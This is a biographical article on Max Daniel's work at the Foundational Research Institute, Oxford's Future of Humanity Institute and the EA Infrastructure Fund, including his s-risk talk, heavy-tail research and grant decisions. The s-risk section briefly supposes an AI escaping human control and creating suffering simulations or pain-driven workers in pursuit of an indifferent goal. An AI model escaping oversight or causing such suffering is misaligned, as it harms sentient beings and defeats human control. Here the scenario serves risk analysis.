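# Max Daniel's career, from the Foundational Research Institute to EA Funds and Coefficient Giving

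## The career in outline and the years at the Foundational Research Institute

Max Daniel has worked since about 2016 in organisations of the effective altruism movement, first as the head of a small research group, then as a researcher and project manager, and later as a grantmaker. He holds a master's degree in mathematics, with a minor in philosophy, from Heidelberg University. His posts so far:

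- Mid-2016 to 2018: head of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a research group inside the Effective Altruism Foundation in Berlin.
- October 2018 to autumn 2020: research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford.
- From autumn 2020: project manager of the same institute's Research Scholars Programme, in which early-career researchers drew a salary and chose their own questions.
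- From March 2021: member, and later chair, of the committee that runs the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for work that helps other altruistic projects do more good.
- Before November 2022: chief of staff to the philosopher William MacAskill during work on the book *What We Owe the Future*.
- Since November 2022: Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, where he is now a Senior Program Officer.

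He has also sat on boards, among them that of Forethought, which on its page *Max Daniel* lists him as chair.

Most of the dates come from employers. Coefficient Giving's staff page, *Max Daniel*, dates his arrival to November 2022. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* lists him among the scholars leaving in the autumn and gives his next job as project manager. The mid-2016 start is less certain because it rests on a comment under rosehadshar's *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020). The commenter joined the programme's first cohort in October 2018 after working at the Berlin foundation and FRI since mid-2016. The comment is very probably Daniel's, but this is inferred from the matching work history.

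Daniel's exact title at FRI is also unclear. He describes the job as "running" the organisation, while Jonas_ and SamDeere (2021) wrote in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* that he "led the research wing" of the foundation. Both descriptions put him in charge of the group without giving a formal title.

### The foundation in Berlin

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to help others. Many of its members are longtermists, who believe that the effects of our actions on the very long-term future matter greatly. Some believe these effects matter more than anything else about what we do. Human extinction would prevent all the good that might have followed, so longtermists tend to worry about existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

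FRI also took the long view, but it started from suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Someone who holds such a view will want to know what kind of future humanity's survival would lead to, because a civilisation that spread across the galaxy could multiply misery as well as happiness.

FRI's parent body, the Effective Altruism Foundation, had its legal seat in Basel and an office in Berlin. In its plans for 2018, it listed three projects: raising money for charities (much of it from professional poker players), building the German-speaking EA community, and running FRI. It described its vision as a world without extreme suffering.

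FRI was very small when Daniel arrived. It began in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, and spent $28,422 the following year, according to the *Transparency* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), as FRI is now called. Its funding grew sharply in 2016, when the Effective Altruism Foundation gave it half of the foundation's unrestricted donations, CHF 438,622, and donors earmarked a further CHF 52,394. For 2018 the foundation planned a budget of CHF 318,188 and five to nine full-time posts for the institute, with reserves for sixteen months. By comparison, the successor charity spent £2.36 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry.

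The institute's few researchers covered a wide range of subjects. Lukas Gloor wrote on tranquilism, a theory of the value of experiences on which reducing suffering takes precedence over creating happiness. Caspar Oesterheld worked on decision theory, the study of rational choice, and wrote a long article on "multiverse-wide cooperation", the idea that if the universe is vast enough to hold distant agents who reason as we do, our choice to cooperate is evidence that they cooperate too. Kaj Sotala published on how quickly artificial superintelligence could arrive. For 2018, the institute planned to add surveys of what people believe about population ethics, a typology of the worst futures, and "worst-case AI safety", the search for technical work that would make the worst outcomes less likely even if alignment as a whole failed.

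The foundation also wrote that some FRI researchers would probably leave during 2018 to continue their work in academia, and it hoped FRI could become a hub for a scattered network. Oesterheld and Daniel both left that year, Daniel for Oxford.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017* is unusually frank about the foundation's management problems. The foundation had doubled from about 12.5 to 25 full-time equivalents during 2016, and it later judged that it had grown too fast, without adequate long-term planning in some areas. A first attempt at a strategic plan in early 2017 largely failed. In the first half of that year, managers hired several interns they had no time to supervise. The foundation overestimated its funds in July and corrected the error in August. It also surveyed FRI's researchers at great length on basic strategic questions, and afterwards doubted that the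 results had justified the time.

Of these mistakes, only the survey concerned FRI by name, and it was minor. A year later, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) admitted a more serious one. It wrote that it had not put enough priority on consolidating its internal research and publishing a research agenda, which would likely have improved coordination inside and outside the organisation. Such coordination is an important part of the work of a research group that hoped to act as a hub. The period overlaps with Daniel's last months at FRI, though the foundation blamed no individual.

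In 2017, Daniel taught workshops at a seminar of the Studienstiftung, Germany's most prestigious student scholarship foundation, lectured in Zurich on the state of AI safety, and sat on a panel with the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would change the world. His best-known appearance that year was a talk in Boston.

### The talk on s-risks

Daniel (2017) presented *S-risks* in June 2017 at EA Global, one of the movement's main conferences, to an audience new to the topic. He began with a scene from the television series *Black Mirror* in which Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, refuses to work as the virtual butler of a smart home. An operator called Matt speeds up her time, so that she lives through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this because he needs her to comply, and takes no pleasure in it.

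The idea of an s-risk (the "s" stands for suffering) dates back to at least 2016. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* lists a paper on risks of astronomical suffering by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor from September of that year, although the foundation's review describes 2017 as the year it developed and introduced the concept. Daniel's contribution was to explain the idea so that a stranger could follow it in half an hour.

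Daniel used a classification from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had sorted risks by scope (how many individuals a bad outcome would affect) and severity (how bad it would be for each of them). A fatal car crash is terminal for its victim but personal in scope. Torture for the rest of one's life is arguably more severe. Human extinction would affect every future generation and remove everything of value. Daniel placed s-risks beyond extinction, among outcomes that would affect all sentient life in the universe and, besides removing what is good, add a great deal that is bad. He defined s-risks as risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far, and compared their severity to that of factory farming.

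So the claim in the talk's title, that s-risks are the worst existential risks, is true by definition, and Daniel was open about that. A note at the head of the published text instead requires the suffering to be significant relative to the suffering expected in the future anyway. If the future will contain enormous amounts of suffering whatever anyone does, an event that added comparatively little could still involve far more suffering than all of Earth's history. It would then count as an s-risk under the talk's definition but be too small to count under the note's.

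Daniel set out and rejected the argument that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do simply because they are the worst risks. "Worst" on the map covers only scope and severity. Anyone deciding where to put effort must also ask how probable the risk is, whether work on it can achieve anything (its tractability), and how many people are already working on it (its neglectedness). If s-risks had probability zero, their awfulness would be no reason to work on them. He allowed that a person's values could give strong or even decisive reasons to focus on the worst outcomes, but he did not rely on this. His case needed only the premise that suffering is bad, other things being equal.

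Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. He admitted that such ideas had at first struck him as absurd. But he argued that people judge probability partly by how easily they can recall examples, so they tend to underestimate the probability of events without precedent. He then named two technologies, superintelligent AI and artificial sentience, that people had other reasons to expect. Artificial sentience is the capacity of a machine to have experiences, and in particular to suffer, which most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow in principle.

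Daniel expected someone to bring up Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that hell is so bad that one should live religiously however unlikely hell may be. He replied that Pascal's hell comes from one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, with nothing to make it likelier than rival hells, whereas worries about s-risk come from scientific theories and considered probabilities for how the future may go. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it is less effective against the objection that very small probabilities should not steer decisions at all, however large the stakes. Answering that objection requires arguing that the probability is not very small, which again depends on the comparison with AI extinction.

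One reason to think the probability small is that a universe full of suffering looks like a very specific outcome, the kind of thing that only happens if somebody wants it. Daniel agreed that hardly anyone would build an AI in order to create suffering. He thought malice was a tiny part of the problem, and he described ways to arrive at the same place without it:

- The first sentient machines might be "voiceless", unable to communicate in written language. People could create them in huge numbers and make them suffer without noticing.
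- An AI with some indifferent goal might produce suffering as a means. In the stock example the AI wants only to make paperclips. It might run simulations containing sentient beings to learn about paperclip production or to estimate its chances of meeting aliens, or it might create worker programs that learn from something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate.
- Agents competing for resources might harm each other in ways that leave everyone worse off, even if all of them dislike suffering. This was the point of the Greta story, which is far too small to be an s-risk itself.

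War and factory farming served as his historical evidence. Neither, he said, comes from evil intent.

He concluded that s-risks require no technology beyond what people worried about AI already assume, and that anyone who fears AI extinction but not s-risks carries the burden of proof. This argument is a little too quick, because two dangers can share a technology and still differ a lot in probability. In the paperclip case, the AI must first escape human control, and then its simulations or worker programs must also be sentient, suffer, and exist in vast numbers. Each added condition lowers the odds. But some s-risks need no loss of control, because people could fill an otherwise prosperous future with voiceless machines in pain. The comparison therefore depends on how likely artificial minds are to feel anything and how many of them would be built. Daniel gave no figures for either, and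 it is hard to see where he could have got them.

His claims about tractability were modest. He thought that some existing work in AI safety and AI policy already reduced s-risks, though not all of it equally. As a toy example, he imagined guaranteeing that any superintelligent AI would shut down after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction, which could happen long before then, but it would end suffering that might otherwise last for aeons. Disaster shelters and pandemic prevention, by contrast, make human survival more likely but don't much change what happens if humans survive. He also mentioned broader measures, such as stronger international cooperation to make destructive conflicts rarer, and research into which broad measures work. In response to the worry that this work was too weird to attract support, he pointed out that nearly everyone had ridiculed concern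 about superintelligence ten years earlier, and that Bill Gates had since endorsed a book on it.

On neglectedness, Daniel said he knew of no EA organisation other than FRI that explicitly focused on s-risks. He thought this meant there might be easy gains nobody had looked for. He did not expect to persuade everyone in the audience. He ended by comparing longtermists to people travelling in the same car, some anxious to avoid a thunderstorm and others hoping for a summer's day, who would all benefit from comparing maps.

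### Reception, and Daniel's own view

In its 2017 review, the foundation credited Daniel's talk with drawing considerable attention to s-risks within the movement. It also reported that other organisations had taken up the subject, singling out the new Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which had included questions about very undesirable futures in its research agenda and cited FRI's work. When a forum reader asked in 2018 for evidence that the foundation's research was useful, the Effective Altruism Foundation again named the Oxford agenda, along with the positive reception of Daniel's talk on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users take a strong interest in AI risk. These are the foundation's own accounts, and it was asking for donations at the time. The Oxford citation is stronger evidence than the talk's reception because it shows outside researchers using the work, but it is evidence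 for the usefulness of FRI's publications more than of the talk.

The talk drew little attention on the EA Forum, where the link posted by Max_Daniel has 13 points and one comment. Scores were low in those days, but a listing on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, shows posts from July 2017 with as many as 60 points. One of them, with 45 points and 76 comments, was an attack on FRI by Mike Johnson. It appeared some weeks after Daniel's talk in Boston but was not a response to it. Johnson objected to the institute's view of consciousness, type-A materialism, which holds roughly that once you have explained everything a mind does, nothing about experience is left to explain. Daniel's talk did not rely on that view, only on the much more widely shared assumption that a machine could in principle be sentient.

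The foundation also received more practical criticism in private. People said that FRI's presentation of its research was often too long and too broad, and that it might trigger an "absurdity heuristic", the habit of dismissing an idea because it sounds ridiculous. Daniel had raised the same problem on stage.

The text of the talk was updated in June 2019, about eight months after Daniel moved to Oxford. According to the updated passage, some s-risks may not be existential risks. In a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, for example, an s-risk has come true on a colossal scale. But someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard humanity's potential as fulfilled, in which case no existential catastrophe has taken place. S-risks are therefore a subset of existential risks only for people who would not call such a universe a success. The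 same passage attributes the commitment to suffering-focused ethics to FRI and includes an acknowledgement that many people find it more important to ensure a flourishing future.

Daniel has since written that he does not endorse the organisation's suffering-focused stance on ethics, and that he is still a member of its board. It is hard to tell whether he already held this view in 2017, because he built the talk's main argument for people who merely agree that suffering is bad.

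His board service is easier to document, except for its start date. By December 2019 he was vice president of the parent foundation's board, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Investment Policy* (2019). FRI was then becoming the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). It moved its operations to an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and the Swiss foundation ceased operations in 2025. The Charity Commission's *Trustees* page for CLR dates Daniel's appointment to the new charity's board to 13 September 2021. An earlier version of CLR's transparency page named him as a trustee. The October 2026 version omits the trustees' names, but CLR's *Team* page lists him as one of six trustees. Open Philanthropy, his employer since 2022, is among the charity's donors.

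Under English charity law, trustees control a charity's work and management, so Daniel's role at his former employer is more than honorary. CLR's listed purposes are to advance education about emerging technologies such as AI, through research, grants, events and training, and to pursue other charitable aims that the trustees choose. A trustee can serve those purposes without believing that suffering matters more than everything else.

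## Research scholar and project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute

In October 2018, Daniel joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University that studied large questions about humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with initial funding from James Martin, and planned for it to run for three years. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), FHI was short of money in its early years and sometimes took on less relevant projects for the income. It turned to AI after 2009, when one chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk grew into the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

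Much of the institute's work was called macrostrategy, the study of which actions today matter most for the long-term future. FHI tried to teach it through the Research Scholars Programme (RSP), which gave people time to practise.

### How the programme worked

Owen Cotton-Barratt directed the RSP, and its scholars signed two-year contracts. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* page describes it as something between a research degree, a residency and a research fellowship. All scholars had to do some research, but they could also advise governments, write software, teach or set up new institutions, as long as they chose these projects with the long-term consequences in mind.

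Applicants wrote up to 1,500 words listing questions they were curious about, projects that might be valuable, and two proposals they could carry out themselves, with their biggest worries about each. They didn't have to follow through on the proposals. FHI discouraged people who preferred detailed management and people who already knew what they wanted to study, since the latter might do better to start a PhD.

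The program offered some structure to scholars who wanted it. Four times a year, a scholar could choose a project and spend six weeks on it under a supervisor. The second year included a major project of three to six months, with an emphasis on producing something useful. Each scholar met with a personal adviser every two weeks and reviewed their progress each quarter with an advisory board they chose.

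Nine of about 150 applicants started in the first cohort, and ten of about 250 in the second, according to the comments under *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*. FHI planned to take eight more in 2020. A few others turned down offers, so the acceptance rates were slightly higher than 6% and 4%.

An organiser estimated from memory that just under half of the successful applicants were complete strangers to the selection committee. The commenter who is very probably Daniel had a similar impression. He had known none of the other eight members of the first cohort even moderately well, and had never heard of four of them. This pleased him, because he tended to think EA was too insular.

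About 11 of the 19 scholars anonymously answered questions for the same post. The project manager chose and lightly edited the answers while the programme was recruiting, which is a reason to discount the praise somewhat. Scholars liked the freedom, the lunch conversations and the people they met, and one called joining the best career decision available at the time. The complaints were mostly about the same freedom. Scholars had trouble managing themselves, and those who wanted senior people in their own subject felt isolated. One complained of too many talks and seminars, and another said there were too few reasons to deal with anyone outside FHI.

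Some scholars also helped run summer programmes, including the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) research fellowship in 2019 and FHI's own version in 2020, which accepted 27 of about 300 applicants. It is unclear whether Daniel was involved in CEA's 2018 fellowship.

Ten scholars left in the autumn of 2020, and eight of them let the Future of Humanity Institute announce their plans. Three, including Daniel, took or continued jobs at FHI. Among the others, one began a postdoctoral fellowship in AI ethics at Oxford, and another had received $200,000 to run a new research institute. These were respectable results for a programme that hoped to send people into work near FHI's own. But they are weak evidence of how much the two years contributed, because anyone who beat those odds to get in would probably have found something good to do anyway.

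### Project manager

Daniel was one of several people who managed the programme, according to his forum profile (Max_Daniel). His duties were probably similar to his predecessor's, which included answering applicants' questions and talking to scholars who were struggling with the lack of structure. Scholars who wanted to change how the programme worked also raised this with its managers. In September 2020, he published a forum post called *Giving and receiving feedback*, a subject relevant to managing researchers.

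It is unclear exactly when Daniel's job ended. He took on a role at the EA Infrastructure Fund in March 2021, and by November 2022 he had left FHI and finished another job. FHI expected to reopen applications to the programme in 2021, though the pandemic made the timetable less certain than usual. It is unclear whether the programme took another cohort before the institute closed in 2024.

### Extinction, lotteries and heavy tails

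Daniel's main academic publication from these years is *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 article in the journal *Global Policy* that he wrote with Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg. The three lines of defence in its subtitle are prevention, response and resilience. A catastrophe causes extinction only if people fail to prevent it, fail to contain it and fail to survive it. As an illustration, if each defence failed one time in ten when the earlier ones had failed, one threat in a thousand would get through all three, and halving any of the failure rates would halve the risk. A society that spends everything on prevention may therefore miss cheaper ways to reduce the risk.

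Most of his other writing went straight onto the EA Forum. In November 2018, a month after he arrived in Oxford, he posted *When should EAs allocate funding randomly?*, subtitled "An inconclusive literature review". The usual case for a lottery among grant applicants is that reviewers can reject hopeless proposals but are bad at ranking the good ones, so a lottery saves work and avoids favouritism. The case against it depends on how much the good proposals differ. If the best one is worth a hundred times the average, and reviewers have even a slight ability to spot it, a lottery loses a lot of value.

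Daniel spent a lot of time on differences of this size. Roughly speaking, a distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to dominate the total. Human height, for example, is not heavy-tailed. In a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top 1% average about 140, so they account for only 1.4% of the total.

In a Pareto distribution, the standard example of a heavy tail, the proportion of cases larger than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and α determines how heavy the tail is. When α is greater than 1, the top fraction p of cases holds a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total. If α is 1.16, the top 20% hold about 80% and the top 1% hold about 53%.

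In his collected notes, Daniel cited real data that are this lopsided. At Giving What We Can, a charitable pledge organisation, less than 1% of donors accounted for half of the recorded donations. He also cited a paper in which the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that if a set of health interventions all received equal funding, the best fifth would produce 80% of the benefits.

The notes also list several mathematical definitions of a heavy tail, which classify some distributions differently. One is based on how far values exceed a threshold on average. If book sales follow a Pareto distribution with α equal to 2, books that pass 10,000 copies go on to sell another 10,000 on average, and books that pass a million go on to sell another million. Some definitions require infinite variance. These exclude the log-normal distribution, which tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together,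 but other definitions include it. Daniel thought the differences didn't matter for most purposes in EA, and that it was safe to use a weak definition that includes log-normals.

He was more worried about people who see a straight line on a logarithmic plot and conclude that the data follow a power law, the kind of tail a Pareto distribution has. Citing work by Clauset and colleagues, he noted that other heavy-tailed distributions can look almost the same in the data. The difference matters because distributions that agree over the observed range may still give very different probabilities for values far larger than any observed.

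In March 2021, Daniel asked the same question about people in *How much does performance differ between people?* The post received 77 comments and 120 points, the highest score on his list of posts. Employers and grantmakers need to know whether they can predict success, as well as whether past success was heavy-tailed. Book sales, for example, can be very unequal even if no publisher can tell from the manuscripts which book will be the bestseller.

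He had already argued with other forum users about what this meant for EA. Someone influential had told him that the movement mostly lacked "great people", because nobody in it had the talent for many valuable tasks. Daniel found this extremely dubious. He suspected that most such tasks were nearly impossible, or that EA had capable people whom nobody had identified or trained. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, disagreed, doubting that EA had many unidentified people as good as the young researchers it already knew about.

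Daniel replied that he could immediately think of about five such people. He also pointed out that some able programmers, himself included, didn't want to work for the institute or doubted that its work was valuable. The commenter was sceptical about the five, arguing that the best young researchers are unlikely to stay hidden because they work on problems in their own time and publish the results online. The two were partly discussing different problems, since looking for cleverer people makes sense if a job is unfilled for lack of talent, but not if talented people disagree with the employer.

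In an August 2020 post that drew 56 comments, he asked what major new insights longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research had produced since 2015. It was a fair question, since his institute was devoted to macrostrategy and its researchers had few outside measures of their progress.

### Longtermism and progress studies

In May 2021, Daniel published *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, which compares longtermist effective altruism, his own movement, with progress studies, a community that studies what causes scientific and economic progress and how to sustain it. He had set out the argument in an earlier version in his notes, in terms he admitted were somewhat cartoonish.

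Longtermists and people in progress studies mostly agree about the past. Both think the Industrial Revolution enormously improved human well-being and that people underrate it. Looking ahead, those in progress studies worry most about stagnation, because science seems to be slowing down and new ideas are getting harder to find. Longtermists, who also count the hydrogen bomb as a great turning point, worry less that progress will stop than that somebody will mismanage it. They favour "differential progress", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

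Longtermists tend to find progress studies too indiscriminately optimistic. People in progress studies tend to think that longtermists neglect economic growth, and that the risks they fear either aren't real or can be reduced only by encouraging innovation in general. The disagreement is partly about AI, which many longtermists expect to speed up progress whether or not anyone campaigns for growth. Daniel was less sure of this than most of them.

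### The statement on transformative AI

In a short statement on the forum, Max Daniel put the chance of transformative AI this century at about 20%. The term means AI with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. If it did arrive this century, he thought there was about a 40% chance that it would be the best way to influence the long-term future. Together, these estimates give about an 8% chance of both, which he considered worth betting on.

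The statement's exact date is uncertain. Daniel posted it no earlier than 13 December 2019, when he opened his page of short notes, but he had written it a couple of weeks before posting it, for an application. He called the figures "impressions", meaning his views before adjusting for what other people believed, so his all-things-considered estimate may have been different.

His main reasons for taking TAI seriously were "outside-view" ones, which rely on broad trends and comparisons instead of a detailed account of how AI works:

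- Machines had taken over more and more tasks, and he knew of no convincing argument that this would stop short of full automation.
- Expert surveys and extrapolated trends, though weak evidence, suggested that full automation might come this century.
- Some economic models predicted sustained faster growth once machines could do all work.
- Growth had accelerated before, so another acceleration would fit the historical record.

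He concluded only that TAI this century was not "wildly implausible". He said there were several reasons for scepticism but did not list them, which makes the 20% hard to assess, because the reasons he did give all favour a higher probability. He attributed his caution to different starting assumptions and to often finding specific arguments for TAI, including those from FHI and Open Philanthropy staff, less convincing than he had expected.

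One commenter was "really surprised" by the 20%, which seemed very different from the views of Daniel's peers. The commenter cited recent successes in deep learning and a growing understanding of the human mind, and was unconvinced by the published lists of things AI still lacked, since researchers were already working on those gaps.

The estimate now looks low. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although AI had not yet changed the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

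### Which actions are robustly positive?

Daniel's case for working on TAI started from a general worry that the long-run effects of our actions are extremely hard to predict, and did not rest mainly on the danger of AI escaping control. In simple cases, such as helping a stranger across the road, you have no idea whether the act will lead to a better or worse future, so you can treat the unknown effects as cancelling out. In harder cases, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

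Daniel had defended this view on the forum in October 2019. In *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, Pablo (2019) had shared a draft paper arguing that deep uncertainty undermines many of effective altruism's priority rankings. Daniel agreed with much of this. For example, giving to the Against Malaria Foundation changes population size, which affects economic growth, technology, the number of farmed animals and the risk of extinction. He saw no valid argument, based on consequences alone, for preferring that charity to the Make-A-Wish Foundation.

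A commenter called Halstead objected that this argument proves too much. People are also uncertain about how their choices will affect their own lives, but nobody concludes that it's fine to walk into traffic. Daniel answered that our own lives are much easier to steer. Someone who hates a new job can quit, but someone who rescues a drowning child can do little if the child grows up to be a dictator. He also argued that a person's own future is shorter and less exposed to strange considerations that could overturn the calculation.

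He did not think people should stop giving. He argued that habits like donating 10% of one's income are valuable almost entirely for their symbolic and indirect benefits, such as maintaining a community's norms, much as environmentalists may refuse to fly. Stefan Schubert asked whether those benefits would last once everyone knew this was why giving mattered. This is a good question because donors who believe they are saving lives may be less willing to give just to send a signal.

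Daniel made two exceptions to his pessimism. He thought we were justified in expecting good results from avoiding human extinction and from acquiring resources for longtermist goals, although neither was obvious. The TAI statement applies the second exception. People who saw TAI coming early could gain influence over it before others understood how much it mattered, an advantage he called an "epistemic rent". He considered this a more robust reason to work on TAI than any particular story about how AI might cause a catastrophe.

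In June 2023, a forum user asked Daniel whether he still believed this. Daniel said he did, and that he knew of no other type of action he would consider "robustly positive", at least from a strictly consequentialist perspective. He meant that some actions of these two types are robustly positive, and that others could fail or do harm. For example, an attempt to prevent extinction might make it more likely, and people might misuse resources raised for good purposes. He had changed his views on particular strategies and pitfalls, but not on either type of action as a whole. He did not revisit the 20% in his reply.

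The doubts that led Daniel to these two exceptions also apply to the exceptions themselves. Preventing extinction is good only if the future is likely to be worth having, which his former colleagues in Berlin had reasons to question. Resources are useful for almost any goal and can be saved until people know more, but their value still depends on who ends up controlling them and what those people do with them.

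## Grantmaking at the EA Infrastructure Fund

In March 2021, while helping to run the RSP at Oxford, Daniel took on a second role deciding which projects should receive donors' money. EA Funds collects donations and distributes them through four funds. Three pay for direct work on animal welfare, global health and development, and the long-term future. The fourth, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), pays for work that could make direct work more effective. When its managers took public questions in June 2021, they gave examples such as running events, spreading information and raising money for effective charities.

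In 2021 the legal entity behind EA Funds was CEA, which runs the movement's events, courses and online forum. According to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for the EAIF went to CEA. EA Funds and CEA must later have separated, because EA Funds wrote in 2026 that it had rejoined CEA in mid-2025. Under the new arrangement, CEA runs its own programmes and the EAIF can fund research or new organisations that CEA wouldn't take on itself.

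No staff page, profile or fund report shows that CEA employed Daniel. His forum profile mentions the EAIF but no job at CEA, and he wrote in 2021 that most fund managers did the work alongside their main jobs. The previous managers were volunteers, but it is unclear whether Daniel was.

### Appointment

EA Funds recruited the new managers between December 2020 and February 2021 without advertising the posts. Jonas_ and SamDeere explained that managers control large sums and see sensitive information, so EA Funds wanted people it or its advisers already knew. Existing managers, trustees and advisers nominated candidates, who could nominate others, and 66 new people applied. Candidates evaluated a sample grant and wrote down ideas for projects the fund could start. In most cases, at least two reviewers graded the work without knowing whose it was. EA Funds then held interviews and checked references.

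Four people made the final choice, including Owen Cotton-Barratt, who directed the programme Daniel was managing and had written a paper with him. Panel members stayed out of some decisions because of conflicts of interest, but it is unclear whether Cotton-Barratt stayed out of this one.

The first committee consisted of Daniel, Michelle Hutchinson, who worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and Buck Shlegeris, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their terms were two years, and the first round was a trial. Jonas Vollmer, the executive director of EA Funds, filled in as chair.

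Daniel became chair between early June 2021, when Vollmer was still doing the job, and December 2021, when Daniel signed a grant report as chair. He still held the post in July 2022. The date he stepped down is unclear. The profile Max_Daniel now describes the job as a past one, but it also lists a report on grants from June 2023, so he may have kept some role until then.

### From application to published report

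Applicants could request anywhere from $1,000 to more than $500,000. The fund managers first rejected applications that were obviously irrelevant. One manager took the lead on each remaining application and might interview the applicant, ask for references and consult people who knew the field. The managers then voted. They could approve less than the applicant requested, or refer the project to a private donor. The lead manager wrote a public report and showed it to the grantee before publication. Grantees could ask for a shorter report or, with good reason, for anonymity.

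Managers with a conflict of interest were supposed to stay out of the vote. In one case, Daniel withdrew retroactively from a decision to give Jakob Lohmar $88,557 for a doctorate at Oxford, after an update to the rules covering Daniel's position at the university.

In the first round, the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) considered 58 applications, not counting those it screened out at the start, and reported 26 grants totalling $1,221,178. The individual grants add up to $10,000 more than that. The previous managers had already approved two of the grants, totalling $110,000, to a charity that raises money from professional athletes. According to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021), the money was paid out on 2 April. The detailed report followed in June.

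The largest grant was $248,300 to the research organisation Rethink Priorities, for interns and surveys about EA. The smallest was $1,787 for a German podcast. Daniel took the lead on seven grants, worth $129,028.

### A children's book, a wiki and the world's institutions

Tony Morley, a writer and father of three, wanted to produce *Human Progress for Beginners*, an illustrated history for children under 12 of how life has improved since the Industrial Revolution. He asked for no salary, and the $25,000 was mainly for an illustrator. Some fund managers were sceptical because any benefits would take a long time to arrive and people might accuse the fund of improperly influencing children.

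Daniel was strongly in favour. He thought that stories of past successes could make readers more ambitious about doing good, and that children were especially unlikely to learn at school about the Industrial Revolution's effect on human well-being. He had published his comparison of longtermism and progress studies three days before the report appeared, and he thought both communities would help to promote the book.

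Daniel's rough estimate put the grant's cost-effectiveness in the same range as the average activity of 80,000 Hours. He didn't take the number seriously, but he thought such estimates could rule out hopeless grants, and it didn't rule out this one. Since the estimate couldn't distinguish a good project from a mediocre one, the case depended mostly on Daniel's high opinion of Morley and on several managers' feeling that they would have loved the book as children. Daniel admitted there was a significant chance that Morley would never finish it or that few people would notice it, but he considered the grant a good bet because a big success would be worth so much. The report moved at least one reader, Neel Nanda, from strongly sceptical to tentatively excited.

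Daniel's largest grant of the round was $34,200 for Pablo Stafforini to continue leading a wiki on the EA Forum. Stafforini had written 80,000 words in six months under an earlier grant. Daniel thought a good wiki would help newcomers, who often complained that they couldn't find clear summaries of the movement's ideas. But most similar projects had failed, and he wished Stafforini had explained why this one would be different. He also suspected that Stafforini should have written less and shown his work to readers sooner.

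The fund later checked on this grant by paying $1,700 towards an outside evaluation of the wiki by Nuño Sempere. Partly because of that evaluation, Daniel renewed the grant on different terms, with Stafforini spending 20% of his time looking for something more valuable to do.

Daniel found the Effective Institutions Project much harder to judge. Its leaders asked for $70,000, mostly to pay Ian David Moss to work on improving how important institutions make decisions. Daniel mainly worried that better decision-making helps an institution achieve its goals, whether or not this is good for the world. He asked, for example, whether anyone should want the US Department of Defense to be better at forecasting progress in AI. He believed that nobody had a good answer to many such questions.

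He also worried that a mediocre group could discourage better ones from starting. But he wasn't confident in his own judgement of the field, and most people who knew the group's work well thought highly of it. The fund gave $20,417 for a method of identifying the world's most important institutions, and later another $25,000 to apply it. Starting small was sensible, though Daniel recognised that he might learn little from the work about whether to fund the group again.

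### Where should the bar be?

Daniel wrote that his most important uncertainty in many of these decisions was where to set the funding bar, the minimum expected good per dollar that a project must offer. The EAIF still had about $2.3 million, so it had to decide which projects were too weak to fund even though it could afford them. Daniel could imagine one reasonable strategy under which the fund would have made a few more grants, and another under which it would have made fewer than five, turning down most of the projects it actually supported.

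His colleagues had no agreed answer either. When a forum user asked about the bar for funding, Hutchinson replied that she often compared a grant with spending the same money on anti-malaria bednets. She was inclined to fund things and see how they went, but she also wanted most donors to be able to see the point of each grant. Another respondent, probably Daniel, was less strict and thought it was enough for a clear majority of donors to endorse the fund's overall way of making decisions.

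Another manager thought the bar for funding mattered less than it seemed, because more than half of the good they did through the fund came from the best quarter of the grants. Daniel's research on heavy tails would suggest this pattern. The manager still wanted to make 30% fewer grants, partly because they thought paying people to fail at work that doesn't suit them was unhealthy for the movement.

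Daniel's own bar for small grants was fairly low. He recommended $5,000 for Steven Hamilton to extend an undergraduate thesis on how donors can avoid giving a charity more than it can use, though he wasn't convinced this was a significant problem. He also backed a $12,000 feasibility study for discussion software, despite his pessimism about similar products. Both applications were good, and he thought his doubts might be wrong.

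### The later rounds of 2021

The fund grew quickly over the year and approved a larger share of what it received:

| Period | Grants | Total | Acceptance rate | Grants Daniel evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 26 | $1,221,178 | about 45% | 7 |
| May to August | 42 | $1,700,346 | 71% | 4 |
| September to December | 68 | $2,445,941 | 78.5% | 13 |

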